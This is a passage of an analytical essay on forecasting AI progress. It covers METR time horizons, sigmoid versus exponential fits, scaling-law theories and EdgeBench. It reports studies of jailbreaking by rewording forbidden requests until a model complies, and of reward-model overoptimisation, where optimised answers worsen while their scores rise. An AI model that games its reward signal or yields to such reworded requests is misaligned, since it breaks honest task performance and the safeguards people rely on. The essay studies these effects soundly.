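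Logarithms suit these measurements better because the uncertainty in a horizon is roughly proportional to the horizon. An error of several hours is normal for a model like Claude Opus 4.5 but impossible for GPT-2. The upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate on the old suite and 2.3 times on the new one.

Taking logarithms also gives a sharper test of the sigmoid. The relative growth rate of a logistic curve is proportional to 1 − h/γ, so it falls from the start and has halved by the inflection point. On a logarithmic axis the curve therefore flattens throughout, and its doubling time keeps getting longer. The measured doubling time instead got shorter, from 210 days to 185 and then 135. These figures come from few models, but they are evidence against any single logistic curve fitting the whole record.

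Neither axis necessarily measures ability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no scale on which each unit is always the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Without one, whether progress is "exponential" depends partly on the scale used. For example, Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AIs, so some of the growth in time horizons across that range took little improvement. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was already past 30 minutes in February 2025, so this can't explain the faster doubling during the rest of that year.

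### Two technologies multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also offered a reason to expect levelling. Their two-part model treats the horizon as a product:

h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d))

The function b describes the base model, which improves with more data and parameters. The function r describes training in step-by-step reasoning and is zero for models without it. If both are sigmoids, a new technology can start improving quickly just as an old one levels off, and the product can look exponential for a while. The fit put the inflection point of the base models at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning at 6 June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off.

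A theorem in the paper works out the general shape for k technologies whose inflection points are evenly spaced:

f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)· … ·σ(x − kα), with α at least 2.

1. Before x = 0, every factor is still growing exponentially, so f grows as e^(kx).
2. Between 0 and kα, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²).
3. After kα, f stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

In the middle phase, the slope of log f is k − x/α, which shrinks steadily. Each technology that levels off lowers the growth rate by about one unit. With three technologies, the doubling time grows to 1.5 times its original length, then to 3 times, and then growth stops. The theorem describes only the broad shape because its bounds are loose. For three technologies with α = 2, the upper and lower limits early in the middle phase differ by a factor of about 8,000.

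This model must level off because it is a product of curves that all level off. The proof therefore can't establish whether a further technology will arrive, and Ge and colleagues leave that question to experts in the field. The theorem also predicts slower and slower growth on a logarithmic axis, but the measured growth sped up. The fitted version can accommodate this because reasoning switches on partway through, whereas the theorem assumes that every technology is present from the beginning.

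They say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and they did not offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They call continued exponential growth plausible, but their abstract makes the stronger claim that the data do not support exponential growth even over short periods. The fit in raw minutes is too weak to justify that claim.

### What the next models did

Data that contradicted the sigmoid already existed when the paper came out as a preprint dated 9 February 2026. According to the log on METR's time-horizon page, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, with a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, with a horizon of about 12 hours. The lower end of the wide interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 hours, well above a ceiling of 3 hours 20 minutes.

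Ge and colleagues also mention linear growth as a possibility. A straight line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025 rises by about 14 minutes a month and reaches 3.75 hours in February 2026, which is also too low. An exponential starting from GPT-5 gives 4.1 hours if the time horizon doubles every seven months, which is still too low. If it doubles every 4.3 months, the forecast is 6 hours, just inside the interval.

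Cotra, who works at METR, also made a forecast that soon looked too low. On 14 January 2026 she forecast the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. The seven-month trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised this to a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Five weeks later, Opus 4.6 was already halfway to her median. It solved four of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than 8 hours reliably, and 14 of them at least some of the time. In March she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

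Forecasts have also overestimated progress. ryan_greenblatt recalls that in early 2025 there were reasonable arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new assessment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Results were weaker on work that needs judgment. METR asked AIs to design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of the designs useful. The AIs were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

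These results refute one fitted curve, the sigmoid with its inflection in June 2025. A sigmoid with a later inflection point would have passed all of these tests, so horizons may still level off.

### How late a slowdown becomes visible

An exponential that matches a logistic curve early on is twice as high as that curve at the inflection point (see the opening section). Its excess over the logistic curve is therefore 100% there and halves with each doubling time before that, so three doublings earlier it is 12.5%. The table converts doublings into months at 4.3 months each.

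| Position | Months from inflection | Share of ceiling reached | Exponential is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 doublings before | 22 before | 3% | 3% |
| 3 doublings before | 13 before | 11% | 12.5% |
| 2 doublings before | 9 before | 20% | 25% |
| 1 doubling before | 4 before | 33% | 50% |
| Inflection point | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 doublings after | 9 after | 80% | 400% |

METR's interval for Opus 4.6 covers a 12-fold range, so no one could detect a gap of 12.5%, or even 50%, from one model. Data from several models would make a gap easier to detect, but a year before the inflection the doubling time has lengthened only from 4.3 to 4.8 months.

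METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve. It has seen no sign of slowing, and the left side of a logistic looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data could produce very different ceilings. The second reason is correct, but it conflicts with METR's description of the logistic as a poor fit. A logistic fits the data well with almost any ceiling, so the data cannot identify which ceiling is right. The absence of slowing rules out only ceilings close to the present horizon.

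The limits of the task suite make a slowdown even harder to detect. Suppose the true ceiling were 100 hours, Opus 4.6 were exactly on the curve at 12 hours, and the early doubling time had been 4.3 months. Nine months later, the leading horizon would be 37 hours, compared with 51 hours for an exponential from the same starting point. Both are well above the 16-hour limit of METR's May 2026 suite, so that suite could not have distinguished the two forecasts. METR had also measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

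### Four trends through the same results

Moss's reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, compares shapes more fairly than the Wharton paper did, because it fits every trend with the same likelihood and the same model of task difficulty. It estimates each AI's ability, each task's difficulty and the trend in ability over time together, instead of first calculating horizons and then fitting a line to them. A linear trend in ability means exponential growth in the horizon.

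Four trends fitted the data almost equally well. Their leave-one-out scores, which sum the log probabilities of held-out results, differed by at most about 6 points, and their predicted probabilities were about equally accurate. But their forecasts for a 50% horizon differed greatly.

| Trend in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
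| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never | – |

Moss links the target horizon of 125 years to the AI Futures Project's forecasts of fully automated coding. Going from one month to 125 years takes 10.6 doublings. The linear trend takes 46 months to get there, at 4.3 months per doubling, while the quadratic trend takes 25 months, at an average of 2.4 months per doubling.

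The saturating trend supports the general argument of Ge and colleagues much better than their sigmoid did. It fits the data about as well as the other trends and usually levels off at a time horizon below one month but far above the 3 hours 20 minutes that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 exceeded. However, the newest model in the analysis was GPT-5.2, so it did not include Opus 4.6. The power law could also have represented slower-than-exponential growth, but its fitted exponent indicated faster-than-exponential growth.

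A METR researcher replied that results going back to GPT-2 would probably favour the linear trend or a slightly accelerating power law. Moss then refitted all four trends to the longer record, and their scores came even closer, to within about 3 points. None of the smooth trends fit the longer record well, because growth has a visible kink around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024. A line with one break might have fit better, but Moss did not try one.

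Errors in the level of the horizons affect the forecast dates less than the shape of the trend does. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of METR's analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 4.3 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves every forecast date by five months, whereas switching from the linear to the quadratic trend moves the 125-year date by two and a half years. The doubling time itself could be biased if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, because their times would understate how long those tasks are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

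### Faster than exponential

Some forecasters expect each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the one before. The simplest formula with this property is a hyperbola, h = a/(T − d), where the horizon h goes to infinity as the date d approaches T. The horizon doubles each time the remaining time halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the previous one. Kwa and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the models up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better.

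That result is strong evidence against a pure hyperbola and weak evidence against milder acceleration. In the more general formula h = a/(T − d)^n, each doubling takes 2^(-1/n) times as long as the one before. This ratio is 0.5 for a pure hyperbola (n = 1) and 0.9 when n = 6.6. Moss also tried a formula that reaches infinity on a finite date, but the data provided practically no information about that date, and the estimate hardly moved from the initial assumption.

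Suppose the next doubling takes 4.3 months and each later one takes 10% less time. After 13 months, the horizon is about a third higher than under a steady exponential, a gap well within METR's measurement error. A horizon that starts at one month reaches 125 years in 29 months instead of 45, and becomes infinite 43 months after the first doubling begins. An infinite horizon would mean only that the length of a task no longer limits what the AI can do. Cotra suggests this might happen in part because people already divide projects of many months into shorter pieces, so an AI that reliably handled two-week tasks might make progress on much larger projects. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a large project well is itself a long task.

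The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used an accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. Just after GPT-5 scored an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter under tdo's post read the scenario's chart as showing 4 hours at the end of 2025. A METR researcher later said that the newest model in Moss's analysis, which he thought was Opus 4.5, had scored 42 minutes. The curve was therefore nearly six times too high, and Opus 4.6 was still far below it in February 2026 at 1 hour 10 minutes. These results refute that curve in the same limited way that Opus 4.6 refuted the sigmoid, since acceleration could still start later or be gentler.

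### The AI Futures Project's November update

The group's newer forecasts depend much less on time horizons. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much. A company has roughly reached this point when it would rather lose all its human researchers than give up its AIs, even if the humans were the best in the world. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the team member who expected the fastest progress, had given even odds of this happening before 2029.

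The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland and colleagues report that its central estimate is progress at about twice the historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. From these figures they derive a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, then extrapolate several quantities.

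| Quantity extended | Assumption | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | Straight line at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Workers' reports of how much AI speeds them up | Exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Recent changes continue | Late 2027 |
| Extra speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks | The factor per point rises in a straight line | July or December 2027 |
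| The group's full simulation, limited to runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | Automation speeds up further progress | Median February 2027 |

The exponential below the straight line in the top row gives a date about a year later because the two describe different quantities. We can therefore infer little about how soon a forecast places an event from whether it is called "linear" or "exponential", unless we know what is on the vertical axis.

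I would put the least weight on the last row, because even in the most aggressive version of the group's simulation, a speed-up this large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. The forecast in that row therefore rests on the few runs that matched one estimate. Lifland and colleagues looked for why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later. The estimate is also hard for outsiders to check. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

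### Does a trend last about as long again?

If the data can't show when growth will stop, a rule of thumb might help. The blogger Scott Alexander has suggested expecting a trend to last about as long again as it already has. A standard justification is that we are equally likely to be looking at any moment in the trend's life. The chance that it continues for at least another r times its present age is then 1/(1 + r), which is 50% for r = 1. The chance that it ends within a further third of its present age is 25%, as is the chance that it continues for more than another three times that age.

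The estimated end date depends on when the trend began. If it began with GPT-2 in February 2019, it was 7.8 years old in early December 2026, and the median end date is 2034. If it began with the faster growth at the start of 2024, it was 2.9 years old, and the median end date is late 2029. The horizon would grow about 11,000-fold if it doubled every seven months until 2034, and about 270-fold if it doubled every 4.3 months until late 2029. The chance of lasting at least another year is 89% for the longer trend and 74% for the shorter one.

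Kwa and colleagues' original result provides a small test of the rule. In March 2025 the seven-month trend was six years old, so under the rule it had even odds of lasting until 2031. It ended early because growth had already sped up in 2025. The rule allowed a 14% chance of an end within a year, so one such case does little to refute it. But the case shows that a trend can end without progress slowing, which people who use the rule to predict levelling tend to overlook.

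The rule's answer also depends on which variable measures the trend's length. If training compute grows fourfold a year, another 7.8 years of the trend means about 50,000 times more compute. If the rule is applied to compute instead of time, it predicts that the trend will continue only until compute doubles, which takes six months. The rule gives no basis for choosing between the two. It is a reasonable warning against announcing that a long trend is about to stop, but it can't replace evidence about what drives the trend.

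### Horizons on real work

All these curves describe performance on test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into benchmark horizons because METR had no reliable measurements for the strongest models. At 80% success, these horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same model and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the converted horizon is 26.7 hours, which Naam gives as 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes.

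Part of the gap may come from tasks that no AI could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of internal tasks are impossible, for instance because the AI lacks access to something it needs, then an 80% success rate overall requires 94% on the rest. With METR's average slope, that alone makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter. The conversion from the index adds uncertainty, and Naam had little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of the other two companies.

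A constant gap of a factor of 33 would delay the exponential by five doublings, or about 22 months at the recent pace of 4.3 months per doubling, without changing its shape. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark extrapolations did. If that continues, the benchmark trend overstates growth in useful work as well as its present level. But June to October is less than one doubling at the recent pace, so the internal series is too short to show whether real work follows a slower exponential or some other curve.

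## Mechanisms: deriving the formula instead of choosing it by fit

Fit statistics, held-out points and longer runs all compare formulas with measurements. Another approach is to derive the expected curve from the process that generates the data. This works best for repeated sampling, where the process is simple enough for an exact derivation.

### Many attempts at the same problem

A language model can give different answers when it attempts the same problem repeatedly. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, generated up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. For Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, coverage of a set of maths problems rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. They modelled the negative logarithm of coverage as a power law in the number of attempts, k,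 a form they took from OpenAI's work on how GPT-4's pass rates depend on training compute. The power law fitted most, but not all, of their curves well.

When coverage is high, its negative logarithm nearly equals the failure rate, the share of problems still unsolved. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that a power law is surprising here. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. When they plotted 128 maths problems separately, the curves were exponential, but the average over the same problems followed a power law.

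The explanation is that p differs between problems. Let f(p) be the density of p, meaning how common each value is.

1. The average failure rate after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k·f(p) over all values of p.
2. When k is large, only problems with a small p still contribute, and for these (1 − p)^k is approximately e^(−kp).
3. Suppose that f(p) is approximately C·p^(c−1) near zero. Substituting u = kp turns the integral into C·k^(−c) times the integral of u^(c−1)·e^(−u).
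4. The remaining integral doesn't depend on k, so the average failure rate falls as k^(−c).

After k attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with p below about 1/k, and their share shrinks as a power of k. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions an average that follows a power law requires this density near zero.

If p is uniform between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1). The next table compares this case with two slightly different ones. In the third column, p is uniform between 0.001 and 1, which multiplies the failure rate by 0.999^k. In the last column, one problem in 1,000 is impossible, and p is uniform between 0 and 1 for the rest.

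| Attempts k | p uniform from 0 | Smallest p is 0.001 | 0.1% of problems impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 9.0% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.90% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.037% | 0.20% |
| 10,000 | 0.010% | 0.00000045% | 0.11% |

The three failure rates stay within about 10% of the power law up to 100 attempts. After that, the first continues as a power law, the second starts to fall exponentially near k = 1/0.001 = 1,000 attempts, and the third levels off at a floor.

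Both exceptions occur in practice. Schaeffer and colleagues also analysed jailbreaking, in which someone rewords a forbidden request until a model complies. Most models' curves followed power laws, but Llama 3 8B Instruct's fell faster than any power law. It complied with every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of extremely resistant requests to sustain a power law. Brown and colleagues' results for Llama-3-70B-Instruct on 128 school maths problems had a floor. Coverage could not reach 100% because one reference answer was wrong, so that problem effectively had a p of zero.

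The distribution of p can therefore help identify the right formula when the early part of the average curve can't. Measuring it can also take fewer attempts than extending the whole curve, because only the unsolved problems need more. In the uniform example, 1% of problems remain unsolved after 100 attempts. Giving only these another 9,900 attempts each brings the total to about a fiftieth of what 10,000 attempts at every problem would require.

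Knowing the process doesn't remove the need to extrapolate. If a problem has no successes in 10,000 attempts, we can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 0.0003. It might be one in 10,000, one in a billion or zero. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fit a smooth distribution to the measured success rates and assume that it continues below the smallest rate they can measure. On synthetic data, this estimated the exponent with roughly a tenth of the error of a straight-line fit to the average curve. But those data followed a known power law, so the test doesn't show how often real power laws continue.

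Results on any finite benchmark must eventually depart from a power law. Once only the hardest solvable problem remains, the failure rate falls exponentially toward zero, or toward a floor if some problems are impossible. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws are common partly because benchmark designers deliberately include problems of widely varying difficulty and because researchers pay more attention to striking patterns.

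### Exponential learners and a power-law average

Psychologists had a similar dispute about practice. People get faster at a task as they repeat it, with large gains at first and smaller ones later, and early researchers described the average response time with a power law. *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018) treats the power law as an artefact of averaging over people whose individual data are better described by an exponential. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort had argued for exponential curves in 2000, and *Power laws of learning and forgetting* describes a later simulation in which averaging exponential curves produced a power function.

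Suppose that the time a person could still save falls as e^(−rt) after t sessions, and that the learning rate r varies between people with density e^(−r). The average is then exactly 1/(1 + t), a power law in 1 + t, although no individual follows one. After ten sessions, the power law correctly gives an average of 9% of the possible saving remaining, but a person with r = 1 has only 0.005% left.

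Anderson (1999) lists objections to the power law beyond the one about averaging. Heathcote and Mewhort argued that most researchers had fitted power laws without a floor, and that exponentials might fit better once the formula included one. Another objection was that the power law holds only approximately when people change strategy during practice. In most of the experimental set-ups that *Refining the Law of Practice* examined, individual data favoured a delayed exponential, in which the speed-up starts slowly, over the plain exponential.

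### Why training loss might follow a power law

A language model's loss is also an average over tokens that range from easy to almost impossible to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that this loss is a sum of many parts that shrink at different rates. As compute grows, the fastest-shrinking parts disappear and the slowest power law dominates, while anything that shrinks even more slowly looks like a floor. This would justify the common practice of leaving the smallest models out of a fit. The idea is also testable, because a sum of falling power laws can only get flatter on logarithmic axes. It therefore can't explain why the curve for Großmann and colleagues' materials networks got steeper after a break.

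Other theories derive the exponent from something measurable. Michaud, Liu and colleagues' 2023 quantization model assumes that a network learns many separate skills, starting with the most frequently used. If skill frequencies follow a power law with exponent 1 + α, a network that has learned n skills has a remaining loss proportional to n^(−α). If n is proportional to the number of parameters N, the loss falls as N^(−α). If each skill also takes a fixed number of examples to learn, n grows with the amount of data D as D^(1/(1+α)), and the loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). The later sparse autoencoder model by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath has the same relation between frequency and remaining loss, with features in place of skills.

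The quantization model also implies that a single skill should appear suddenly even though the total loss falls smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues found that loss dropped abruptly on some tokens but gradually on others. They explain the gradual drops by saying that those tokens depend on several skills. That is plausible, but it makes the prediction hard to refute unless someone can identify the skills beforehand.

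In *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, Sharma and Kaplan instead derived the exponent from the dimension of the data. By the same patch calculation used for sparse autoencoders on curved manifolds, if a network divides a d-dimensional space into N small regions, its squared error falls as N^(−4/d). Sharma and Kaplan checked this on artificial tasks where they could vary the dimension and measure it separately from the exponent.

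Bahri and colleagues developed the theory further in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*. They distinguished this regime from one in which the loss approaches its infinite-data or infinite-width limit with an exponent of 1, whatever the dataset. This prediction is a strict test of the theory because the exponent can't be adjusted to fit the data, and their experiments on standard networks broadly agreed with it.

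A more recent theory is based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. Liu, Liu and Gore argued in 2025 that, because of this, interference between features makes the loss fall as 1/m when superposition is strong, for a wide range of feature frequencies. They also examined the overlaps inside published language models and found strong superposition, which is valuable evidence because it comes from the models' weights rather than the loss curve.

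These theories all produce power laws but predict different exponents. The table compares the simplest version of each theory with Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of Hoffmann's formula, where α is the exponent for parameters and β is the exponent for data.

| Theory | Prediction | Predicted value | Refitted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | β = α/(1 + α) | β = 0.26 | β = 0.37 |
| Data dimension | β = α | β = 0.35 | β = 0.37 |
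| Superposition | α = 1/3, if depth grows in proportion to width | α = 0.33 | α = 0.35 |

The standard errors of both refitted exponents are about 0.02, so this comparison counts against the simplest quantization model and is compatible with the other two. But the result depends on the fit, since Hoffmann and colleagues' original β was 0.285, much closer to the quantization model's value. The superposition prediction also depends on how developers enlarge their models. If the number of parameters grows as width to the power 2.5 instead of 3, the predicted α is 0.40.

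The dimension theory has a similar problem. An α of 0.348 implies a dimension of about 11, but Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076, from a formula without a floor, implies about 53. The theory can help choose between those formulas only if someone first measures the dimension of text independently and accurately enough.

In 2026, Barkeshli and colleagues found power-law losses on random walks even when the data had no power-law structure, so a power-law loss does not require power-law skill frequencies, although they may still matter for text. Zaher and colleagues' 2026 experiments with autoencoders on artificial manifolds support a role for dimension, but an autoencoder has a much simpler task than a language model.

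The power law might also end at a different point under each theory. In the quantization model, it lasts as long as ever rarer skills keep following the same frequency law, much as the power law in repeated sampling depends on ever smaller values of p. In the dimension theory, it ends when the regions become smaller than the finest structure in the data. Under superposition, it ends when the model is wide enough to give every feature its own direction, because the interference then disappears. To forecast that point, researchers would need to know how many skills or features text contains, or how fine its structure is, and they can't learn any of these from a loss curve that is still straight.

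### EdgeBench: choosing between S-curves

In most of these cases, the theory came after researchers had settled on a form. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead used a theory to choose between forms that fitted almost equally well. The ByteDance team gave five AI agents 134 long tasks, including software projects, scientific analyses and games. Each agent had 12 hours per task and could submit its work repeatedly and learn from the feedback. The team recorded each agent's best score so far, from 0 to 100, and averaged it over the tasks.

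The table compares four S-curves and a straight line in the logarithm of time. The second column gives the typical error of each, in points. The last column gives the ceiling each curve implies for Claude Opus 4.8 if the curve passes through the agent's average scores of 39.0, 48.1 and 51.3 at 2, 6 and 12 hours.

| Curve | Error | Process that could produce it | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 0.390 | Earlier progress helps with what remains | 55 |
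| Log-probit | 0.398 | Difficulty is the product of many independent factors | 54 |
| Log-Gompertz | 0.402 | Growth winds down as a system matures, as in tumours | 56 |
| Weibull | 0.404 | Independent attempts eventually succeed | 53 |
| Straight line | 0.717 | Constant progress per doubling of time | None |

The data clearly favour levelling off, but the four S-curves fit almost equally well. Zhu and colleagues say that the choice "cannot rest on fit", and they prefer the log-sigmoid because of its mechanism. The choice barely affects the forecasts because the ceilings differ by only about 3 points. By 12 hours, the agent had reached more than 90% of each ceiling.

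Their theory treats a task as a network of small achievements, each worth part of the score. Let x be the share that the agent has unlocked. Unlocked achievements help it reach locked ones, so if the connections are well mixed, the rate of progress is proportional to x·(1 − x). Progress is slow at first, when little is unlocked, and at the end, when little is left to unlock. The theory also assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the search required by the same factor. The equation therefore uses log t instead of t, giving dx/d(log t) = β·x·(1 − x), whose solution is the log-sigmoid.

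As with the product-of-sigmoids theorem for time horizons, the curve levels off by assumption, because the total number of achievements is fixed. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that longer runs might make new achievements possible and raise the ceiling.

The theory also requires the tasks to have similar midpoints and speeds. Otherwise, the average of many log-sigmoids can be smooth and S-shaped without being a log-sigmoid. The curves for the six types of task look different, which casts some doubt on this assumption. Zhu and colleagues found that the fit improves as they average over more tasks, but averaging would smooth many kinds of curve. Individual tasks often show long plateaus and sudden jumps, so here too we can learn little about any one task from the average curve.

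Another test of the mechanism compared one continuous 12-hour run by Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate 2-hour runs, each started from scratch, on 17 tasks. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the separate runs 36.1. This is good evidence that independent attempts don't explain the agent's progress.

This result is much weaker evidence for the log-sigmoid. Any process in which earlier work is useful later would give the same result, and an agent that restarts also has to spend time reading the task and rebuilding a first version. The test rules out one explanation for the Weibull curve but not the curve itself, because other processes could produce it.

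### A story for every curve

This points to a general objection to choosing a form by its mechanism: if researchers already know what the curve looks like, finding a process that would produce it is a weak test. Zhu and colleagues could name a process for every curve they considered, and someone who preferred the Gompertz curve could have given a different explanation of why agents slow down. Different mechanisms can also produce the same form, as when skill frequencies, data dimension and superposition all lead to a power law in training loss.

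Researchers may also derive one formula but fit another, which weakens the support the derivation provides. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* assumes that each rule a program discovers covers a small share μ of the possible candidates. With N rules, the chance that a new candidate is not yet covered is about e^(−μN), so the number of rules grows as dN/dt = K·N^k·e^(−μN). This growth slows but never stops, and when N is large, N is roughly proportional to the logarithm of time. The study then fits a more convenient formula, a·t^k/(1 + μ·t^k), which instead levels off at a/μ.

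The ceiling therefore comes from the substitution, not the mechanism. The convenient formula lost all five forecasting tests to a plain power law, which is evidence against the formula but not a direct test of the theory. Testing the theory would require fitting the original equation.

A mechanism deserves extra weight when it correctly predicts something other than the curve it was meant to explain, especially if rival mechanisms predict something different. In the rule-discovery programs, μ is the share of candidates that one rule covers, so it can be measured without fitting the curve. In one of the five long runs the fitted μ was negative, which is impossible for a share and suggests that the constant was absorbing some other feature of the curve. Researchers could instead generate random candidates, count how many the existing rules cover, and estimate μ before looking at the growth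 curve. If the growth rate then slowed as that estimate implied, the mechanism would have passed a test that a flexible formula could not pass just by adjusting its constants.

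## Safety decisions when the formula is uncertain

Developers often have to decide how far to train a model, or whether to release it, while several formulas still fit the evidence. Sometimes every plausible formula leads to the same decision, but the choice of formula matters a good deal when developers decide how hard to optimise a model against an imperfect measure of quality, or predict rare harmful behaviour from a small test.

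### Too much optimisation against a reward model

People cannot rate every answer that a language model gives during training, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then adjust the language model to get high scores from the reward model. But the reward model makes mistakes, and further optimisation increasingly favours answers that it scores too highly. Eventually the answers get worse while their scores keep rising, which researchers call overoptimisation.

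In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) looked for a formula for this rise and fall. Because human ratings are expensive, they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers and the one that the smaller reward model scores highest is kept. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself is updated to produce higher-scoring answers.

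The scale variable is d, the distance from the starting model. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 when n is 1,000.

| Method | True reward | Distance at the peak | All gains lost at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d·(α − β·d) | α/(2β) | 2 times the peak distance |
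| Reinforcement learning | d·(α − β·log d) | e^(α/β − 1) | 2.7 times the peak distance |

The constants α and β come from the fit. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which moves the peak further out. (A chart caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum reward. It is the distance at which the maximum occurs, and the maximum itself is α²/(4β).)

To see how much the choice of formula can matter, suppose the logarithmic formula is true with α = 1 and β = 0.3, and a developer has seven measurements between d = 2 and d = 5. The best-fitting quadratic formula has α = 0.929 and β = 0.084.

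| Distance d | KL divergence | Logarithmic formula | Quadratic formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.58 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.01 | 2.03 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.59 | 2.54 |
| 7 | 49 | 2.91 | 2.39 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 (peak) | 0.65 |

The quadratic and logarithmic curves differ by at most 4% over the measured range, but the quadratic peaks at a divergence of 31, just beyond the data, and the logarithmic curve peaks at 106. Stopping at 31 still yields 87% of the best possible reward if the logarithmic formula is right, while continuing to 106 yields only 25% if the quadratic is right. A developer who doesn't know which formula is right therefore risks less by stopping at 31.

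Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of a new experiment up to n = 60,000. The extrapolation was short in terms of d, which rose only from 2.4 to 3.2, or by about 30%. The reinforcement learning formula was tested less strictly. They fitted it to results at small distances and compared it with results at larger ones, but they had already used the full curves to choose the formula.

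Gao and colleagues also tried other formulas for reinforcement learning. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) removes an unrealistic infinite slope at d = 0, but the resulting formula extrapolated much worse. Another candidate, d·(α − β·d^γ), becomes the quadratic best-of-n formula when γ is 1 and approximates the logarithmic formula when γ is small. The best fits had a small γ, so the logarithmic formula suits these data better than the quadratic one. Gao and colleagues still advise caution in extrapolating, because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately and stronger ones might break the trend.

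### Does the reward have to fall?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. They trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. The logarithmic formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well as the logarithm. Their data included the peak, so the remaining uncertainty is mostly about how quickly quality falls after it.

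In 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the true reward from a simplified model of the problem. With M human comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the gain is at most

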